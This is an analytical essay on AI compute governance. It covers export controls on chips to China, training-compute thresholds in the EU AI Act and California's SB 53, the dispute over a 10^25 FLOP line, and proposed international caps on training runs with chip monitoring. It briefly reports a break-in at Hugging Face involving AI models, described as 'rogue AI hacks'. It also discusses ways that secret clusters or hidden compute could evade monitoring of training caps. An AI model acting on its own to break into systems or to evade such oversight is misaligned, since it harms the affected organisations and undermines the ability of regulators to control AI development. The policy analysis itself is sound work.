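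A smaller national share of compute matters more for experiments and serving customers, which together use far more compute than final training runs. A developer with too few chips can protect its most important training run by testing fewer ideas or limiting customers' use of its models. Its best model will then make the company look less short of chips than it is.

There are signs that Chinese AI companies are short of compute. Moonshot's president has said that the company can't simply scale up its compute, and MiniMax and Z.ai spend far less on compute than Anthropic. DeepSeek gave up about 15% of the processing units on its H800s to move data over the chips' restricted links.

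This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the controls. MiniMax and Z.ai have much less money than Anthropic and would have bought fewer chips even without the controls. Large clusters of unrestricted chips also use resources to move data, so the export rules don't account for all of DeepSeek's 15%. And a company's president has reasons to say that a shortage encourages ingenuity.

Chinese companies' efforts to get around the controls are evidence that the controls have some effect. The companies wouldn't rent chips in Malaysia or buy them through intermediaries if they could get equally good ones at home for the same price. Smuggling and foreign rental show that the controls don't block all access, but also that they make compute more expensive or less convenient.

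### What each side would need to show

Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unrestricted chips. Critics of export controls need to show that these developers would have done about as well as they did, and defenders need to show that they would have done much better. A good Chinese model or a large smuggling case doesn't establish either claim.

A rough prediction helps. Compute for frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year. If methods also get three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold. A rival that has a tenth of the leader's training compute, with the same methods and the same rate of growth, should reach each level of effective compute

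ln(10) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 0.85 years

after the leader, or about ten months. The best Chinese open models have recently appeared two to four months behind on test scores. A three-month lag is what this calculation would predict for a rival with half the leader's compute.

Chinese developers may have more compute than their spending suggests, including rented or smuggled chips. They may also make up for a shortage by learning from the leaders' papers and models, or test scores may understate how far behind they are. If learning from the leaders is the main reason the measured gap is small, the critics are right, because withholding chips then gains little time on individual models. If the main reason is smuggling and rental, the controls were poorly enforced and might work better with those gaps closed.

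American open-weight models offer a crude comparison, since their developers face no chip restrictions. At release, Amazon Ergo was further behind the closed frontier than DeepSeek-R1 or Moonshot's last two major models were. Chip access alone evidently doesn't determine how far an open model lags. But Amazon may have put less effort into Ergo than Moonshot put into its flagship.

The loosening of export controls in December 2025 could have been a test in the other direction. During the following year, Moonshot's lag shortened by about a month between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Critics of the controls can cite this as proof that restrictions don't matter, while defenders can attribute it to the sale of H200s. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which companies received the chips, when, and what they used them for.

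Defenders of the controls have a more promising case about scale. They would need to show that Chinese companies turn customers away, ration use or charge more than foreign hosts do for the same open model, and that these problems ease when chips become available. The 2027 deadline for rental licences is a useful test because it may cut off a large amount of compute on a known date. If Chinese developers can replace those chips quickly, their prices and usage limits should barely change. A sharp rise in prices or a run of delayed releases would support the defenders' case.

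With similar models, a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only a tenth as many agents, but this limit is partly temporary. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, the rival could match the leader's current number of agents, at their current ability, in about 11 months. If the rival gets only the roughly 3-fold yearly saving from better algorithms, it would take about two years. Having fewer chips therefore only delays a task that needs a fixed amount of work, such as searching one country's networks for known flaws. In a continuing contest between two states' agents, however, the leader can use the same savings to keep its tenfold advantage.

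The controls also burden countries that aren't rivals of the United States. Gupta and Reddie argue that rationing compute makes poorer countries depend on software and cloud services from richer ones, while doing little about the surveillance tools they already face. The November rule makes buyers in five countries apply for licences because of what other companies there might do. These burdens are easier to justify if the controls slow military uses that need large amounts of compute, but Gupta and Reddie doubt there are many such uses.

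### Rival states and small groups

In the November rule, the bureau lists dangers including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation", which require very different amounts of compute. A chip shortage limits a state that wants to run thousands of AI agents against foreign networks, because that takes a lot of chips, while a disinformation campaign needs only a handful of old ones.

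Chip export controls were designed to keep a rival country's total compute below that of the government imposing them, by restricting sales to companies based there. They can succeed even if some chips get through, as long as the difference in scale remains. Keeping a dangerous capability from small groups requires much stricter controls, because a single successful group, in any country, may be enough to cause the harm.

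Kimi K3 can run on 24 H100s, which have about 3% of the processing performance at which the rental rule starts to apply. A criminal group based in Europe, with no Chinese owner, wouldn't need a licence to rent them anyway. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some models' weights, but no administration enforced it, and its repeal removed that control along with the quotas.

The controls might still affect small groups indirectly, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. If a chip shortage slowed those companies, criminals would have to wait longer before they could download new models. That would help only until another developer released an equally capable model for download. American companies are free to do so, and they can buy all the chips they can afford.

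## Thresholds in law and proposed caps on training

Export controls restrict who can buy or rent chips. Several laws instead regulate whoever trains a model, and use the amount of training compute to determine which models are covered. Developers who train a model above a compute threshold have duties such as publishing a safety report. Compute caps, which would forbid training above a set amount of compute, have so far only been proposed.

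### The lines in current law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its training compute. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold.

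President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the US government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, low enough to cover ESM3 and Evo 2. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California passed its own law, SB 53, later that year, also with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes after the original training run. National Law Review explains that developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. Those that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting their affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing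 catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee points out that the law sets no standards for these documents. A developer only has to explain whether and how it manages the risks.

New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

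At October 2026 rental prices, a run at the EU's line costs about $19 million and one at California's about $190 million.

### How many models each line will cover

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, because the largest training runs keep growing and more companies can afford a run of any given size. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models such thresholds will cover. They expected the total compute used for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for about 90% of training compute.

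In April 2025, about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two of them with more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning expect 165 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above the higher one (45 to 148). They also tried a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, making it easier for a regulator to plan its staffing.

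These totals include models that will be available only in China, where neither European nor American rules apply, so they don't forecast how many models each law will regulate. The true totals could be higher, because the database leaves out many lesser-known models. The forecast also relies on outside estimates of training compute. If those are generally too high, as Anthropic says they are for its own models, fewer models have crossed 10^26 than the forecast assumes.

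A compute threshold that rises with the largest training runs can miss later models that have a particular dangerous capability, because the compute needed to reach that capability falls over time. If a legislature had set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2025, it would have to raise it about fivefold a year to keep up with the largest runs, reaching 1.25 × 10^28 by 2028. To keep covering the same capability, it would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 by 2028 if the compute needed drops 3-fold a year, or to 10^23 if it drops 10-fold a year. A run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $190,000 at October 2026 prices, so the law would then apply to many universities and small companies.

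A threshold that rises over time therefore suits rules about new and poorly understood capabilities, which appear first in the leading developers' models. It does not protect against older capabilities that have become cheap to develop.

### What the count leaves out

When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a better model. In an article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that this relationship has become less reliable.

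Reinforcement learning is one reason training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's capability. OpenAI probably made o1 by giving GPT-4o additional reasoning training, which likely took less than a tenth of the compute used for pretraining. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, though part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed the score very little. If a developer pretrained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and added a tenth as much reasoning training, the model would be far more capable, but the total of 9.9 × 10^24 would still be just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, but it gives each operation the same weight as one in pretraining.

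For a distilled model, regulators usually count only the compute used to train the student. Epoch gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Biden's order did not. Generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, though Epoch calls that an extreme case. Developers now also use models to write entire practice environments, with tasks, tools and scoring rules, and it's unclear how much of that compute they would have to count. Current rules don't count the compute used to train separate reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning. After release, tools such as a code editor or web search can improve a model's results with no further training.

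Counting more kinds of compute wouldn't solve this, because nobody knows how much capability each kind adds or how the kinds interact. Epoch says that if better pretraining were the only change, legislators could cope by updating the threshold periodically.

Heim and Koessler had already answered this kind of objection in 2024. They recommended using a compute threshold only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Tests of the model would then determine which precautions its developer has to take. Epoch largely agrees that compute can still serve as a filter, and adds that an auditor can check after training how much was used.

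A threshold used as a filter doesn't have to measure capability accurately, but it must rarely miss a dangerous model. If it catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary testing, but a dangerous model below the threshold may get no outside testing at all. The threshold should therefore be low, and the duties it automatically triggers should be light. SB 53's duties are light, but its threshold now looks too high.

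### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 while describing its threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish defended this position on 4 December and disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. He said that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss some highly capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

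*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the break-in fell short of the law's reporting threshold. If McCandlish is right about the reason, the OpenAI models involved had also taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. But a lower compute threshold might not have made the break-in reportable, because SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly, and most of the kinds it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so California would probably need to widen that definition too.

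State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Newsom should have signed his stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have imposed heavier duties, but its threshold was also 10^26. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The main opponent of the lower threshold is David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser. In October he criticised a federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks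 Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November he said the threshold was about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, and argued that small firms would struggle with costs that large ones could easily absorb.

Public compute figures don't support the hundredfold comparison. Even Grok 4, the largest known training run, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier with less than ten times the proposed threshold.

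Sacks's argument is stronger for later years. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run will fall from $19 million to under $6 million in three years, and many start-ups can raise that much. A fixed threshold will therefore cover companies that are not leading developers. How much it burdens them depends on the duties it imposes. A company that spends $6 million on a training run can afford to publish a report about it, but repeated independent testing could be a real obstacle.

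Anthropic's recommendation concerns large developers, so a revenue test like California's would answer much of this objection. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million test to SB 53 in July 2025 to protect small start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. With a similar test in the federal bill, a start-up could train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP without taking on the heaviest duties until its revenue had grown.

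Sacks also suspects that Anthropic wants rules that hold back its rivals, and in August he accused its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of trying to create a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replies that licensing doesn't always let established companies control their regulator. McCandlish says the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it trains more efficiently and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26. That is some evidence of Anthropic's good faith, though a company with its revenue can pay for the extra paperwork far more easily than a new competitor.

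California's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to change the law's definitions, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* agrees that the state should keep updating its definition of "frontier", but argues that the law should remain limited to the most advanced developers.

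### Rules based on revenue or measured capability

The statute (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, Public.Law) sets out what the department should look for in a new definition. The definition should be simple, people outside the company should be able to verify it, and developers should be able to work out whether the law covers them before they train or deploy a model. These are sensible tests for any such rule, and each of the main options does well on some and badly on others.

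| What triggers the duty | Can a developer tell before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Who can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the planned model and data | With difficulty, unless they can see the company's records | Efficient developers and those who distil stronger models |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | New companies that live on investment |
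| Measured capability | Only as a forecast | Yes, if testers get access to the model | Developers who hide a model, or whose model has abilities the tests miss |

A rule based on a company's size avoids arguments about which operations to count. It can cover a small distilled model, an unreleased model and the experiments behind both, provided the same company made them. Epoch suggests regulating organisations partly for this reason. But revenue is a poor measure of what a young company can build. Moonshot, for example, reportedly raised $500 million, which could pay for a very large run but doesn't count as revenue. A test based on annual spending on compute would cover such a company earlier.

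California's heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both the compute test and the revenue test. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that must first be a frontier developer. A company with billions in revenue therefore has no duties under the law if all its training runs stay below 10^26 FLOP, however capable its models are. If Kaplan is right that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure, this gap will matter more each year. The state could close it by applying the law to any company that meets either test, with lighter duties for small ones.

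A threshold based on measured capability is closest to what lawmakers are trying to control. Its main disadvantage is that nobody can test a model before it exists, and by then someone may have stolen it or its own agents may have caused harm. Pretraining loss could help, since developers can forecast it from smaller runs. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan welcomes the idea but warns that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A company could stop at the agreed loss and keep making its model more capable that way, much as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3.

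California may end up relying less on any single threshold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. These duties are much heavier than SB 53's, so Sacks's concern about small firms applies more strongly to them.

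### Proposals to forbid large training runs

A company that complies with these laws may still train a model of any size. Some researchers want governments to be able to forbid very large training runs, mainly because they fear AI systems that people could not control.

A group led by Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about this danger, drafted an international agreement in 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal if monitored. Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to move to a data centre that inspectors could monitor.

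Barnett, who works at the same institute, uses this draft in *The Closing Window* to examine how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI. He concentrates on training because it is much easier to restrict than use. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The agreement has to prevent a catastrophically dangerous model from being trained at all, because even if the developer were ordered to delete it afterwards, a state couldn't prove to its rivals that no copy remained. The agreement would let people keep running existing models, on the assumption that none of them is that dangerous.

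Monitoring would begin at the chip factories, so that new chips went only to approved data centres. Inspectors would also need a way to distinguish training from inference without seeing customers' private data, and to confirm that any permitted training was small or narrow enough. If rival states didn't trust the monitoring equipment, they could demand full details of every job. As a last resort, they could have the chips switched off and inspect them, but nobody could earn money from the chips while they were off.

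Governments may be the hardest to monitor. A state that expects a ban could stockpile chips, and many states won't let foreign inspectors into a military data centre. Even an honest government would struggle to prove that its military sites contained no large cluster.

The agreement would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or makes it easier to train a model across scattered machines. Plan A, a proposal by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, would instead require developers to publish their algorithmic advances, as backslashN and another commenter describe it. Publishing them is supposed to be safe because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. The monitored projects would also have to move fast enough to stay ahead of anyone working in secret. Because secret projects would get the latest methods, Plan A depends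 even more heavily than the draft agreement on finding the hardware.

### How long a cap holds

Better methods would gradually defeat a fixed cap. Let C_danger be the compute needed to train a dangerous model on the day the cap takes effect, C_cap the largest legal run, and g the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. After t years, the dangerous model takes

C_danger ÷ g^t

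The cap stops working when this equals C_cap, because anyone can then train the dangerous model legally. Solving for t gives

t = ln(C_danger ÷ C_cap) ÷ ln(g)

If the danger level is 10^26 FLOP, the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the compute required falls 3-fold each year, t is 4.61 ÷ 1.10, or about 4.2 years. The table gives t for other rates and other estimates of the danger level, with the cap kept at 10^24 FLOP.

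| Yearly fall in compute needed | Danger at 10^25 | Danger at 10^26 | Danger at 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 11.4 | 17.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Barnett cites the same range of estimates, from 3-fold to 60-fold. The highest rate is unlikely to last for years, but a cap would not last long even at the middle rates.

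Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and estimates depend on how much today's models took. Anthropic's disclosure therefore alarmed backslashN, who feared that unmonitored compute might soon be enough for a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov cut his guess of the compute used for the Opus 4 models to a quarter of what it had been. If every estimate for a dangerous model also fell 4-fold, a cap would stop working about 15 months sooner at a 3-fold annual rate and about nine months sooner at a 6-fold rate.

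Nesov is less worried, because the most dangerous capabilities may first appear in larger models. He guesses that training Anthropic's next model, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If that is the first dangerous model, a cap at 10^24 FLOP would remain effective for 6.7 years at the 3-fold rate and 4.1 years at the 6-fold rate.

Governments could lower the cap as methods improve, but this would help only until small secret clusters could train a dangerous model. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40% of their top speed can do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and they would go unmonitored under the draft agreement. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods. Such a cluster could train one in a year after 5.7 years if methods improve 3-fold a year, or after 3.5 years if they improve 6-fold. Lowering the cap on monitored runs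 therefore gains at most about a year and a half. After that, inspectors would have to look for individual servers.

Someone could also combine several clusters. Five of the largest unmonitored ones could do a 10^24 FLOP run in a year, and volunteers have already pooled scattered machines for a run half that size. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of an unmonitored cluster. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, barely enough to train a 72-billion-parameter model in the usual way, so a slightly lower limit would force people to train smaller models or find ways to split larger ones over slow connections. He also suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic produced by training across clusters, though a skilled organiser might disguise it.

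The formula overstates how well caps work because it assumes that everyone trains from scratch. People who already have a strong open-weight model need only the additional compute that would make it dangerous. The draft agreement's separate limit on further training addresses this, but at 10^23 FLOP it is still about fifty times the compute DeepSeek used to distil R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model. For anyone who does start from scratch, however, the formula probably understates the cap's effect, because it holds g constant when the yearly saving should shrink as the required run gets smaller.

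### Whether governments could slow the progress

A cap could change the rate g by affecting researchers' work. If the cap stopped the leaders from training better models, followers would eventually have no better models to distil, and g would probably fall from around 10 towards 3.

A ban on large experiments might lower the rate further, because researchers would miss methods whose advantage appears only at scale. But a limit of 10^24 FLOP per experiment is far above the GPT-2-scale compute that was enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study. A cap on its own would probably not affect most research into better methods.

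Proposals for long caps therefore include direct limits on research. These could make a large difference, because t depends on the logarithm of g. If they cut g from 3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the cap in the main example would hold for more than 11 years instead of four. Barnett thinks governments would need some such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Enforcing them would be much harder than counting chips. A new training method can begin as a few pages of mathematics, and a researcher can test it on hardware that nobody monitors. Barnett suggests tracking the relevant researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. He sees some hope because relatively few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and states that keep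 inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of classified laboratories too.

Restrictions on people are also ineffective if AI systems can do the research themselves. A secret project would then need only a copy of a capable model and enough chips to run it. California's recommendations would address part of this danger by giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that an updated version of the FRONTIER Act in Congress treats the same process as a category of catastrophic risk. A state law could apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in California, but it couldn't stop a foreign government.

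If companies agree to slow down, auditors could use compute records instead of interviews to check that they do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model and data it used, and how many chip-hours it took. Auditors would sort the jobs into research that increases capabilities and everything else, and the company would publish the totals. In one example, capabilities research uses 66% of the compute at a company that isn't slowing down and 20% at one that is.

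Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their method couldn't withstand a company determined to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, auditors could tell whether the company had shifted its work away from capabilities research, but the error would be far too large for enforcing a cap on individual training runs. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could hide 60,000 within that error, enough to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 hours. Enforcing such a cap would need separate monitoring that could detect one forbidden job among thousands.

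Because research is hard to slow, it matters when governments start. Barnett considers algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, but thinks weak enforcement and a state's refusal to accept inspections can be reversed. He therefore wants governments to prepare early, even if they don't yet think a ban is justified. The longer they wait, the less time a cap can gain. If training a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today and the compute needed falls 6-fold each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP that took two years to negotiate would prevent such training for only about seven months.
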